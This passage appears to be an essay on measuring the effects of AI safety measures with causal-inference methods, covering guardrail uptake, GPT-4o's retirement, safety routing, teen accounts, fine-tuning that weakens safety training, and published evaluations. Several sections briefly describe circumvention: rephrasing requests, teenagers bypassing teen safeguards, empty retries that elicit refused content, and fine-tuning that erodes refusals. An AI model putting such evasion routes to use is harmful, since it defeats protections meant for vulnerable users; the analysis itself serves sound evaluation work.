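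A developer could adapt the mechanism by asking each user for the smallest monthly discount that would make them keep the guardrail on. It would then draw a random discount for each user and turn the guardrail on for the month if the discount is at least the user's figure. In the invented population, users with resistance of 0.8 would all name the same figure. Their harm rate would be 11.2 with the guardrail on and 26 with it off, which gives an effect of 14.8 without extrapolation.

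This would be harder to do than a pop-up. Berry and colleagues warn that the mechanism is unfamiliar, that researchers have little experience with it outside the laboratory, and that people may have unusual beliefs about randomness or value. The draws would also have to include discounts high enough for the most reluctant users. Measuring the effect on always-takers would mean sometimes refusing the guardrail to people who want it, which is difficult to justify for a safety feature. The design does let the analyst check whether the money itself affects how users behave, because users who name the same figure and get the guardrail will receive different discounts.

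*Selective Trials* (Chassang, Padro I Miquel and Snowberg, 2012) considers a related problem, in which outcomes depend on effort the experimenter can't see. Someone who believes in a treatment may use it more carefully than someone who doesn't, so an ordinary randomised trial may not predict what happens when people choose for themselves. The paper proposes *selective trials*, in which participants can influence their own chance of treatment and so reveal how much they value it.

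A simple version for the guardrail would let users choose between an 80% and a 20% chance of having it on, with a short wait for those who choose 80%. If the more willing half choose 80%, the estimated reduction would be 6 in that half (from 15 to 9) and 14 in the other (from 25 to 11), which average to the ATE of 10. Both halves include people with and without the guardrail, so neither estimate requires extrapolation.

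A guardrail's effect depends partly on users' effort, because a user can take a warning seriously or rephrase the request until it goes through. If users try harder to get round a guardrail they did not choose, its effect will be smaller under a mandate than among equally reluctant users who accepted it for a discount. Data on willingness to pay cannot correct for this by itself, because the same person may behave differently under a mandate than after accepting a discount.

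### Assigning the guardrail directly

A developer that can impose a guardrail on everyone can usually impose it on a random sample first. If it randomly assigned the guardrail across the whole user base, with no choice in either arm, the average rates would be 20 without the guardrail and 10 with it, so the ATE would be 10. That result would not show who gains. But if the developer had recorded what each user chose beforehand, it could compare the arms within each group. The reduction would be 6.8 among the 60% who had accepted the offer and 14.8 among the 40% who had declined it.

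Estimating the mandate's effect requires only the second comparison. The developer can turn the guardrail on for a random sample of the users who declined it and compare them with the other decliners. Existing users keep the guardrail, so nobody loses a protection they wanted. With 10,000 decliners in each arm, the 95% margin of error would be about ±1.5 cases per 1,000 users, around a true effect of 5.92. The straight-line extrapolation had a margin of ±1.8 from a trial with 200,000 users, and it was right only because the lines happened to be straight.

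Even direct assignment works only if people use the product as they would under a real mandate. Users in the sample may find a way to switch the guardrail off, or may stop using the product. If the developer can still follow everyone, comparing the full groups as assigned gives the effect of imposing the guardrail, including any harm among those who switched it off.

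## Evidence on who takes up or avoids AI systems

In the guardrail example, whether a mandate prevented or added to harm depended on the people who had declined the guardrail. To determine this for a real product, a developer needs to know who avoids the safer version and how it would affect them. There is a fair amount of public evidence on who avoids AI products, but very little on the effects.

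### The users who kept GPT-4o

GPT-4o is a 2024 model that many people liked for its warm manner. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that the older models disappeared without notice as soon as an account received GPT-5. After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. At first they had to turn on a setting to see it, but within days it was in the ordinary menu, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

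Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that the newer models had additional guardrails, which screened for possible health concerns and discouraged the kind of relationship some people had formed with GPT-4o. If the treatment is using the newer models, the people who still chose GPT-4o in January were never-takers, because they had kept declining the newer models for months after those became the default. Retiring GPT-4o was therefore a mandate that affected the most reluctant users.

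The 0.1% figure understates how many people were reluctant, because free users had no choice after August. If, for example, one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. But some people who chose GPT-4o on a given day probably used newer models too.

OpenAI said people stayed with GPT-4o because they needed more time to move tasks such as creative ideation and preferred its conversational style and warmth. Studies of the online campaign to save the model suggest similar reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of emotional attachment in about 27% and of practical dependence, such as reliance on the model for work, in about 13%. Many also contained objections to losing the choice itself. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classed 15% of about 57,400 posts as mainly about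 experiences with GPT-4o and a similar share as about trust in OpenAI.

These users' resistance doesn't show whether the newer models reduced harm for them, or by how much. Someone may prefer a warm style without being at any risk. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post, with 10,000 upvotes, whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. If many of the remaining users were like this, they had a high baseline risk. They might benefit more than anyone else from a model that steers vulnerable people towards professional help, or they might get worse after losing a source of comfort. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several GPT models, reports that no earlier published study had tested the claims behind the campaign.

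People who post are also a selected group. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) examined posts from the first 48 hours after the August withdrawal and found that 78.4% of Japanese-language posts described the loss in terms of attachment, compared with 38.2% of English-language posts. The gap could reflect a real difference between users in the two languages or a difference in who chose to post.

It would be hard to trace out a marginal treatment effect (MTE) curve by treating the months from August to February as a series of incentives. The incentives to stay with GPT-4o changed several times, but so did the treatment. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so some people who switched in the autumn were accepting a different product from the one they had refused in August. Resistance to switching may have changed as well. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*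 cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If so, using GPT-4o made people more reluctant to leave it, and their resistance was partly an effect of being untreated. This could violate the MTE framework's requirement that the ranking of users by resistance stay the same when the policy changes.

Retiring the model for everyone on one day also left no comparison group. *The GPT-4o Shock* recommends gradual rollouts and a period in which both models are available, to soften the reaction. Randomizing the order of a gradual rollout would also make it possible to measure the effect on never-takers. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that 0.1% of users was about 100,000 people. If half of them had lost GPT-4o a month before the rest, and about 10% of them had some harmful episode in a month, the 95% margin of error on the effect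 would have been about ±0.4 percentage points, provided that OpenAI could measure the episodes and that few people left. Some did try to avoid the change by rebuilding GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface for developers, where it was still available.

Even a large effect on a small group changes the ATE very little. If the newer models reduced these users' monthly risk by 15 percentage points, as strict mode did for high-risk users in the earlier example, the average over all users would change by only 0.015 points, though 15,000 fewer people would have a harmful episode each month.

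### Safety routing

OpenAI had already begun to override some of these users' choices before it retired the model. In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". The developer Manton Reece (2025) quoted that sentence with approval.

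Later that month, after strong reactions from GPT-4o's users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the system in a statement that Willison reproduced. He said it was a test that decided for each message whether to switch models, even in the middle of a chat, and that any switch was temporary. ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked.

Routing gives the treatment to never-takers at the moments when a safeguard is most likely to matter, which makes later comparisons between models harder to interpret. Suppose that all the harm comes from sensitive messages, each of which carries its own risk, and that when a user has selected GPT-4o, the router sends 80% of these messages to the safer model. Comparing this user with an otherwise identical user who selected GPT-5 would then show only a fifth of the difference between the two models. An analyst who defines D by the model a user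 selected would therefore conclude that the choice of model hardly matters.

OpenAI could estimate the router's effect on people who had chosen GPT-4o by turning it on for a random half of them. It would have to randomise by user, not by message, and look at more than the flagged messages. People who dislike being switched may stop mentioning their feelings, or phrase them so that the router misses them, and the number of sensitive messages would then fall without anyone being better off. Turley mentioned no control group in the statement. OpenAI has reported improvements in how its default model responds to people in distress, but its figures cover only the responses, not what happened to the people.

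### Parental controls and teen accounts

ChatGPT's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, are closer to the strict mode of the earlier examples, since families opt in. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*, a parent invites a teenager to link accounts and the teenager has to accept. Linking adds safeguards against graphic content, sexual or violent roleplay and extreme beauty ideals, among other things. Either person can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent receives a notification if the teenager does, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*.

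A parent and a teenager therefore both have to agree to link accounts, and they may want opposite things. If OpenAI made its alerts to parents more detailed, some worried parents would link accounts for the first time, while some teenagers who had accepted the old version would refuse the new one. The change would create both compliers and defiers, so monotonicity would fail.

Take-up figures for AI safeguards are scarce. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story on OpenAI's first report about teenage users, gives no figure for the share of accounts linked to a parent. The nearest evidence is about devices. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI, 2026) surveyed about 4,000 parents and children aged 10 to 17 in the United States and Australia in spring 2026. Among families with access to a smartphone, 49% had parental controls on it and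 68% had at least one household rule about its use.

Some parents may not opt in because they see no need. In the same survey, 27% of parents said their child had used generative AI in the past week, but 38% of children said they had. If the two samples represent the same kinds of families, at least 11 of every 38 children who used AI (29%) had a parent who didn't report it. These parents have little reason to look for an AI setting. The survey doesn't show whether their children face more risk than others, which is what matters for selection on gains. More than 80% of parents and children in families with controls say the controls work, but that doesn't settle the question either, because it covers only families that use them.

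Parents who set up controls may already talk to their children about what they do online, so the controls would add little. Or they may set them up because something has already gone wrong, in which case the controls could add a lot.

In August 2026, OpenAI replaced part of this choice with a default. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* states that users go into the teen version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. Defaults can bring in people who would never search a settings menu, but teenagers can still avoid this one. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Teenagers can also delete a short prefix from their message to leave the study periods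 that a parent sets.

These tests show that avoidance is possible, but they don't measure how many teenagers do it. A teenager who lies about their age to avoid the safeguards has high resistance by definition. If these teenagers also tend to have the riskiest conversations, the benefit measured among accounts in the teen version will be smaller than the benefit of reaching everyone the teen version was meant for.

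It can be unclear which accounts have received the treatment. The institute's testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. According to Geo News, OpenAI replied that linking and alerts may take hours to become active, so much of the testing may have finished too early. In that case, accounts the testers counted as treated (D = 1) were really untreated (D = 0). The testers answered that some accounts had been linked long enough and still produced no timely alert. An evaluator could settle this by recording both when the family signed up and when each safeguard became active.

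OpenAI's evidence that a safeguard changes behaviour has a different weakness. In nearly half of the teenagers' conversations in which a reminder to take a break appeared, the user paused or ended the chat within five minutes, but some of those chats would have stopped anyway. Suppose 48% of chats with a reminder stop within five minutes. If 40% of similar chats without one also do, the reminder stopped 8% of the chats in which it appeared. It had no effect if the rate without a reminder is also 48%. OpenAI could measure the effect by withholding the reminder from a random sample of chats that would have triggered it.

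### A trial that people avoided

The clearest evidence that people choose based on expected gains comes from a trial of AI tools for programmers. In early 2025, METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, ran an experiment in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects. Tasks were randomly assigned to allow or prohibit the use of AI. A second experiment, which began in August 2025, included more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first (METR, 2026).

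| Developers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative number means that AI saved time. Taken at face value, the estimates mean that AI slowed developers down in early 2025 and may have sped them up later, though both of the later intervals include zero. METR considers the later figures unreliable because AI influenced which developers took part and which tasks they submitted for random assignment. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could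 finish in 2.

The random assignment is valid for the tasks that developers submitted, but those tasks are not typical of their work. METR reports the share of developers who withheld tasks, but not the share of tasks withheld. If developers withheld 20% of their tasks, and AI would have halved the time for those, the average saving over all tasks would be 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50% = 13.2%, compared with the 4% that the trial found among new developers.

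A further bias arose after assignment because some developers were less likely to finish a task if they weren't allowed to use AI. One finished none of those tasks. For example, if half of all tasks take 2 hours without AI and half take 20, the average is 11 hours. If AI halves both times, the average falls to 5.5 hours, a saving of 50%. But if developers abandon half of the long tasks when they can't use AI, the tasks they complete without it average 8 hours, and the measured saving is only 31%.

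Both biases make AI look less useful than it is, so METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. This is uncertain because the argument about held-back tasks assumes that developers can tell where AI will help, and METR's first study found that their own estimates of the benefit could be quite unreliable. If their expectations were unrelated to the real gains, holding tasks back would cause no bias on average. That seems unlikely, though, and at Alibaba the customer-service agents who gained most from an AI assistant used it most. METR also lists problems whose direction of bias is harder to judge. It cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers, and the time records are doubtful for people who ran several AI agents at once.

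The METR trial measured productivity, where the person choosing also gets most of the benefit, so it can't show that the people who would gain most from a safety measure are the ones who want it. It does show how a trial can lose people at one end of the range of willingness, and a safety trial could lose them at either end. In the guardrail example, the average reduction was 10 cases per 1,000 users. If the most reluctant 40% refused to join a trial that might turn the guardrail on, the correct estimate for the participants would be 6.8. If instead the most willing 40% refused to risk being without it, the correct estimate for the participants would be 13.2.

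METR is considering several changes, and a safety trial would face the same trade-offs. Assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI would make it harder for developers to hold back particular tasks, but would drive away more of those who dislike working without it. Giving everyone fixed tasks would remove their choice over tasks, but the trial would then study work they might not otherwise do. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept either assignment.

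### What deployers do next

Companies often fine-tune a general model on examples from their own field, and this can weaken a safety-trained model's refusals even when the examples are harmless. The effect of the original safety training then depends on whether and how the deployer fine-tunes the model.

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that makes this effect easy to calculate. They trained versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, to follow instructions, with and without about 7,700 safety examples. They then fine-tuned these versions further in different ways and measured how harmful the responses were. The last column subtracts one score from the other.

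| Further fine-tuning | Harmfulness without safety training | Harmfulness with safety training | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 3.3% | 60.0 |
| Alpaca, a set of general instructions | 55.3% | 32.3% | 23.0 |
| SAMSum, summaries of chats | 55.7% | 29.7% | 26.0 |
| 100 list-style examples from Alpaca | 79.0% | 69.7% | 9.3 |
| 100 harmful examples | 75.3% | 64.0% | 11.3 |
| Alpaca with some safety examples added | 31.7% | 21.7% | 10.0 |

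Safety training lowers harmfulness by 60 points if the deployer uses the model unchanged, and by 23 if the deployer fine-tunes it on Alpaca. The reduction is small after fine-tuning on the list-style examples because the model is then harmful with or without the original training. It is also small when the deployer adds its own safety examples, because those examples already provide part of the same reduction.

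An evaluation of the model as released therefore measures the effect for deployers who don't modify it. To estimate the average effect across the whole market, a developer would have to weight each row by its share of use. If 80% of responses came from unmodified models and 20% from models fine-tuned on data like Alpaca, the average reduction would be 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 23 = 52.6 points. With an even split, it would be 41.5 points.

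This calculation assumes that deployers do the same thing whether or not the model has had safety training. But some may fine-tune it *because* it refuses too often. Writing A(1) for what a deployer does with the safety-trained model and A(0) for what it does with the other, the effect is

E[ Y(1, A(1)) − Y(0, A(0)) ]

A deployer might use a model without safety training as it is, but fine-tune a safety-trained one on list-style examples. In Hsiung and colleagues' figures, harmfulness is 63.3% in the first case and 69.7% in the second, so safety training would make this deployer's product slightly more harmful. This is an extreme example. Because the researchers chose the fine-tuning themselves, their results show what each choice would do, but not which deployers make it or how common this example is.

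Deployers' choices can be related to the safety effect of fine-tuning even if the deployers don't know about it. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think that most well-intentioned developers are unaware that fine-tuning has made their model less safe. They choose data to suit their product, but Hsiung and colleagues found that more of the safety training survived when the deployer's data was unlike the safety data. With 5,000 safety examples, harmfulness after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 44.7% when the two datasets were similar and 39.7% when they were dissimilar. A deployer's line of business could therefore predict the effect.

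Differences of this size should be interpreted cautiously because fine-tuning is partly random. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open-weight models, from Meta and Mistral, on two sets of harmless instructions. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines details such as the order of the examples. They gave each model 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled. Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, scores for the same model, data and settings ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. That 9-point range is wider than the 5-point difference between similar and dissimilar data, although it comes from different models and a different test. It is far too narrow to explain the fall from 60 points to 23.

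Fraser and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning makes a model less safe regardless of content. They kept the questions in each set but replaced the answers with ones the Meta model had generated. Fine-tuning on these did much less harm, and one pass through one of the sets even made the model slightly safer. New content seems to be the main cause of the harm, so two deployers that run the same fine-tuning software on different data can end up with models that differ greatly in safety.

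Averaging over many seeds gives a good estimate of the typical effect of a type of fine-tuning. But a deployer usually releases a single model, so its users get the result of one run. A company that hosts fine-tuning for its customers could test each finished model and record what each customer changed. The original developer of an open-weight model has no such records.

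## What published safety evaluations estimate

The developer of a hosted chatbot has records of how its model responds to users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) draws on such records to describe an update to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had trained the updated model to recognise distress, calm a conversation down and point people to professional help. The announcement compares how often the models gave undesired responses in three settings, counting a response as undesired if it did not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines.

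| Topic | Production traffic, compared with the August version of GPT-5 | Hard test set, compared with the August version of GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% fewer | 89% fewer (from 73% to 8%) | 39% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% fewer | 61% fewer (from 23% to 9%) | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% fewer | 94% fewer (from 50% to 3%) | 42% fewer |

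OpenAI reports the test results as compliance rates, which rose from 27% to 92% for severe symptoms. The table converts them to failure rates to make the columns easier to compare.

### One update, several populations

The hard test set contains more than 1,000 conversations on each topic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company built such tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. The estimand is therefore the average effect on conversations where the old model was likely to fail.

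Suppose that in 950 of 1,000 sensitive conversations, the old and new models both give an undesired response 1% of the time, and that in the other 50, the rate falls from 70% to 10%. On a test set of only those 50, the rate falls by 60 percentage points, or 86%. Over all 1,000 conversations, it falls from 4.45% to 1.45%, a drop of 3 points, or 67%. A single update can therefore produce both an 89% reduction on a hard test and a 65% reduction in production.

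The clinicians' ratings use a different alternative, GPT-4o, so they are relevant to the people who wanted to keep that model. But the clinicians rated responses to challenging conversations, not to a sample of those people's conversations, so the 39% does not estimate the effect on those people. The ratings are also somewhat noisy, since the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

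Only the production figures describe ordinary use, and OpenAI mentions no comparison group for them. If it compared traffic before and after the update, the 65% also reflects any change in who used ChatGPT and what they wrote. The treatment also includes more than the new model, since OpenAI says it observed the self-harm reduction while introducing both the model and additional safeguards.

### The missing baseline

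A relative reduction gives the absolute effect on all users' messages only when combined with two other numbers:

undesired responses avoided per message = share of messages on the topic × earlier rate of undesired responses to them × relative reduction

OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, and 0.07% of users active in a given week, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Together with the 65%, this gives the first and last terms. Neither the announcement nor the addendum reports the middle term for production traffic, so nobody outside the company can calculate the absolute effect.

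In a million messages, about 100 would show signs of severe symptoms. If the August model had responded badly to all of them, a 65% reduction would have prevented 65 undesired responses, which is the maximum. If it had responded badly to 5% of them, the update would have prevented about 3. The same calculation gives a maximum of 325 per million messages for self-harm and 240 for emotional reliance. These figures assume that the relative reductions apply to the same messages that were counted to estimate how common the signs are, which is uncertain because OpenAI's 65% for severe symptoms refers to "challenging conversations".

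The shares are rough. OpenAI notes that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 0.03% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.04% of everyone else. The detector would flag about 0.07% of users, more than twice the true share.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI began publishing absolute rates in 2026. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card*, released that April, it took recent conversations with the previous model, removed the last reply and had GPT-5.5 write a new one. An automatic grader then counted violations. OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns would violate its harassment policy if no other safeguard intervened.

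OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the general method. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains that the developer uses the rate in the simulation directly as a forecast of the rate after release, and can later check that forecast. Real conversations also contain few cues that a model is being tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the forecasts for GPT-5 models correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time.

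OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives the closest figure to the one missing from the October 2025 announcement. It forecasts that disallowed mental health responses will fall from 0.03% of turns with GPT-5.5 to 0.02% with GPT-5.6 Sol, or by roughly 10 per 100,000 turns. This is an absolute average effect over something close to ordinary traffic. It can't replace the missing figure, though, because it compares different models from those in the announcement and seems to count different things. In October 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages. Disallowed responses to those messages could not make up 0.03% of turns, so either the system card uses a broader definition or the traffic had changed.

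The forecast covers only text conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who discuss their mental health may be more likely than others to withhold that permission. If so, the forecast leaves out many of the conversations about mental health, which are the ones that matter most.

Replaying only the last turn also fixes the rest of the conversation. Write H(old) for the conversations that people have with the old model and H(new) for those they would have with the new one. The replay estimates

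E[ Y(new model, H(old)) − Y(old model, H(old)) ]

whereas the effect of releasing the model is

E[ Y(new model, H(new)) − Y(old model, H(old)) ]

The replay misstates the new model's benefit if that model changes how conversations develop. For example, the old model might encourage a delusion for ten turns before the replay switches to the new one. If the new model would have kept the conversation from getting that far, the replay understates its benefit. The replay overstates the benefit if users would respond to the new model's caution by rewording their requests until it complied.

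Comparisons within one simulation are more reliable than the rates themselves. The April card estimated GPT-5.5's harassment rate at 56 per 100,000 turns. The July card estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's rate at 8.6, but reported no significant difference between the two models on harassment. Most of this gap, which is more than sixfold, must therefore come from changes to the method, and OpenAI warns that its April and July estimates are not comparable. Even the comparison of models is uncertain for rare problems. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing several categories. If it tested ten categories and nothing had really changed, about one false positive would be expected. Mental health and sexual content were the two categories with significant changes, and sexual content got worse, rising from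 0.05% to 0.07%.

Some of OpenAI's later announcements do not give absolute rates. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes brief notes, called safety summaries, that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, together with training to use context more carefully. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, "safe-response performance improved by 50%". If this is a relative increase, the rate could have risen from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different amounts of risk. The starting rate would have been at most 67%, since the new rate cannot exceed 100%. The model safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports results on deliberately difficult prompts, again with a warning that they do not represent average traffic.

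Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Simulations* that most existing evaluations use small, simulated test sets, and that it is unknown how these relate to the language of real users. They reran four published test sets on mental health safety and studied 20,000 real conversations. Most of the team work for Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot and so has an interest in how such products are judged.

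### When chance decides who gets refused

Kireyev uses the randomness in whether a model refuses a given prompt to estimate the effect of refusals on users without running an experiment. The treatment, D = 1, is a refusal in the model's first reply, and the outcome is whether the user sends another message.

The method first selects prompts that a moderation tool scores as at least slightly risky. One statistical model uses a prompt's content and risk score to predict how likely a refusal was, and others predict how likely the user was to continue after a refusal or an answer. The final estimate combines these predictions with what users did. As a check, Kireyev matches refused conversations with answered ones that began with similar prompts.

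The data are public logs covering 15 models. Some models appear in more than one pool of conversations, so there are 19 combinations of model and pool. Thirteen have enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those 13, refusal significantly reduced the share of users who continued, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six estimates are indistinguishable from zero.

| Model and traffic | Effect of refusal on continuing (points) | Distinguishable from zero? |
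|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | −17.4 | Yes |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | −13.4 | Yes |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | −9.8 | Yes |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 | Yes |
| GPT-4o, sample with extra risky prompts | −2.9 | Yes |
| Llama 13B, with no safety tuning | +0.3 | No (−1.2 to +1.8) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, sample with extra risky prompts | +8.2 | No (−5.9 to +22.2) |

The two GPT-4o estimates come from the same version of the model on the same website. Both exclude prompts below the same risk score, so harmless prompts cannot explain the gap between them. Kireyev attributes the gap to differences between the users. If that is right, the effect of GPT-4o's refusals varies with the users, and each platform needs an estimate for its own traffic.

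Kireyev calls the estimand an ATT, but the main text's formula for the principal estimator suggests something else. Let e(X) be the predicted chance of refusal for a prompt with features X, and let m₁(X) and m₀(X) be the predicted chances that the user continues after a refusal and after an answer. Each conversation contributes

m₁(X) − m₀(X) + D × [Y − m₁(X)] / e(X) − (1 − D) × [Y − m₀(X)] / (1 − e(X))

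Averaging this estimate over every conversation in a pool gives the standard estimator of the ATE for that pool. An ATT would give more weight to prompts that the model usually refuses. Suppose the model refuses one half of the prompts 90% of the time, with an effect of −2 points, and the other half 10% of the time, with an effect of −12 points. The ATE is then −7 points and the ATT is −3. The distinction may matter less in Kireyev's data, because the estimates from closely matched conversations differ from the main estimates by a median of only 1.2 points.

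Both estimates require that, among prompts with the same measured features, nothing that affects refusal also affects whether the user continues. Random sampling makes this plausible for identical prompts. It is less certain for similar prompts, since the model may respond to signs of an attempted jailbreak that the measured features miss. In six of the 13 precise estimates, an unmeasured factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result, while a weaker factor could overturn the others.

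The method also requires a model that refuses some prompts and answers similar ones. Llama 2 13B refused 68% of risky prompts, and nearly half of the prompts in its pool had a predicted chance of refusal above 90%. That left too few comparable answers for a precise estimate. The method therefore works worst for the strictest models, where a developer might most want to measure the downsides of refusals.

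An A/B test of refusal policy would estimate the average effect of a policy change on participating users. Kireyev considers such a test preferable for measuring effects on a population. But the test would require deliberately answering some risky requests.

Even a perfect estimate would measure the effect on engagement, not on harm. A user who stops after a refusal may have given up a dangerous plan or taken it to another product. Continuing is just as ambiguous. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo sample, 41% of the messages that followed a refusal were empty, which makes the model try again and often produced what it had just refused. Of the non-empty messages, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. If refusals increase engagement in this way, the business keeps its users even though the safeguard has failed.

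### Trials with people

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023 that compared maths tutors with and without guardrails. Both tutors were based on GPT-4, a model now several generations old. GPT Base resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and GPT Tutor had instructions designed to protect learning. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, and a control group used only textbooks and notes.

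| | Practice grades, compared with control | Later performance without AI, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +48% | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | +127% | Harm largely avoided |

The trial has three groups, so it can estimate the effect of the guarded tutor, GPT Tutor, compared with either alternative. A school that has no AI tutors needs the comparison with no AI, in which GPT Tutor greatly improved practice grades and made little difference afterwards. If students already use ordinary chatbots, the school needs the comparison with GPT Base. GPT Tutor raised practice grades by about 53% (2.27/1.48) relative to GPT Base, and if it completely avoided the later harm from GPT Base, it raised performance without AI by about 20% (1/0.83).

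Bastani and colleagues measured what students could do, whereas OpenAI's figures describe only what its models wrote. However, the trial did not test the guardrail separately from the tutor's other instructions. A tutor that only withheld answers would be unlikely to raise practice grades so far above those of GPT Base, which suggests that the instructions also made it a better teacher. The students also could not choose between the tutors, so the trial cannot show which of them would switch to an ordinary chatbot at home, or whether those students need the safeguards most.

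*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to have access to the internet alone or to the internet and language models without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the main series of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% interval (0.24 to 2.62) includes both a large reduction and a large increase.

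Hong and colleagues analysed these data in two ways. Their full-analysis set keeps everyone in their assigned group and counts people who left early as not succeeding, so it gives the intention-to-treat effect. Their per-protocol set includes only the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The result on one secondary task is significant at the 5% level in one analysis but not the other.

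| Success on one secondary task | With models | Internet only | Difference | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 13.6 points | 0.059 |
| Regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 17.2 points | 0.025 |

The per-protocol analysis leaves out 13 people from one group and 12 from the other, with two successes in each. If the models didn't affect who attended, it estimates the average effect among regular attenders, who may resemble a determined user more than a typical volunteer does. But if frustrated people were more likely to stay when they had a model to ask, the regular attenders in the two groups are different kinds of people, even though similar numbers dropped out.

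Neither analysis estimates a complier effect, because the treatment is use of the models, not attendance. Calculating one requires data on who used the models. Four people in the internet group reported occasional use of AI tools. Even if those four had used the models as much as the other group did, and everyone in the other group had used them, the complier effect on the secondary task would be 13.6/(72/76) = 14.3 points, close to the ITT of 13.6.

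The trial had no third group using the same models with classifiers turned on, so it does not estimate what the classifiers prevent. It also studied volunteers, most of them undergraduates, while the safety concern is about people who intend harm. Such people might be more persistent, or better or worse at getting help from a model.

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tests a browser extension that labels chatbot responses with warnings about problems such as flattery, overconfidence and likely falsehoods. Users can ignore the warnings. The extension recorded participants' conversations for a week without showing the warnings, then showed the warnings in the second week. Nearly all participants reported greater awareness of possible harms, but the researchers found no clear change in behaviour.

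With no control group, the change between the weeks has two parts:

E[Y₂(1) − Y₁(0)] = E[Y₂(1) − Y₂(0)] + E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0)]

The subscripts are weeks, and 1 and 0 mean with and without warnings. The first term on the right is the effect of the warnings in the second week. The other is the change that would have happened without them, for instance because people had different tasks that week or had started thinking about chatbots after filling in a survey about them. Elangovan and colleagues therefore say that they cannot attribute the survey changes solely to the tool, and they compare behaviour only descriptively.

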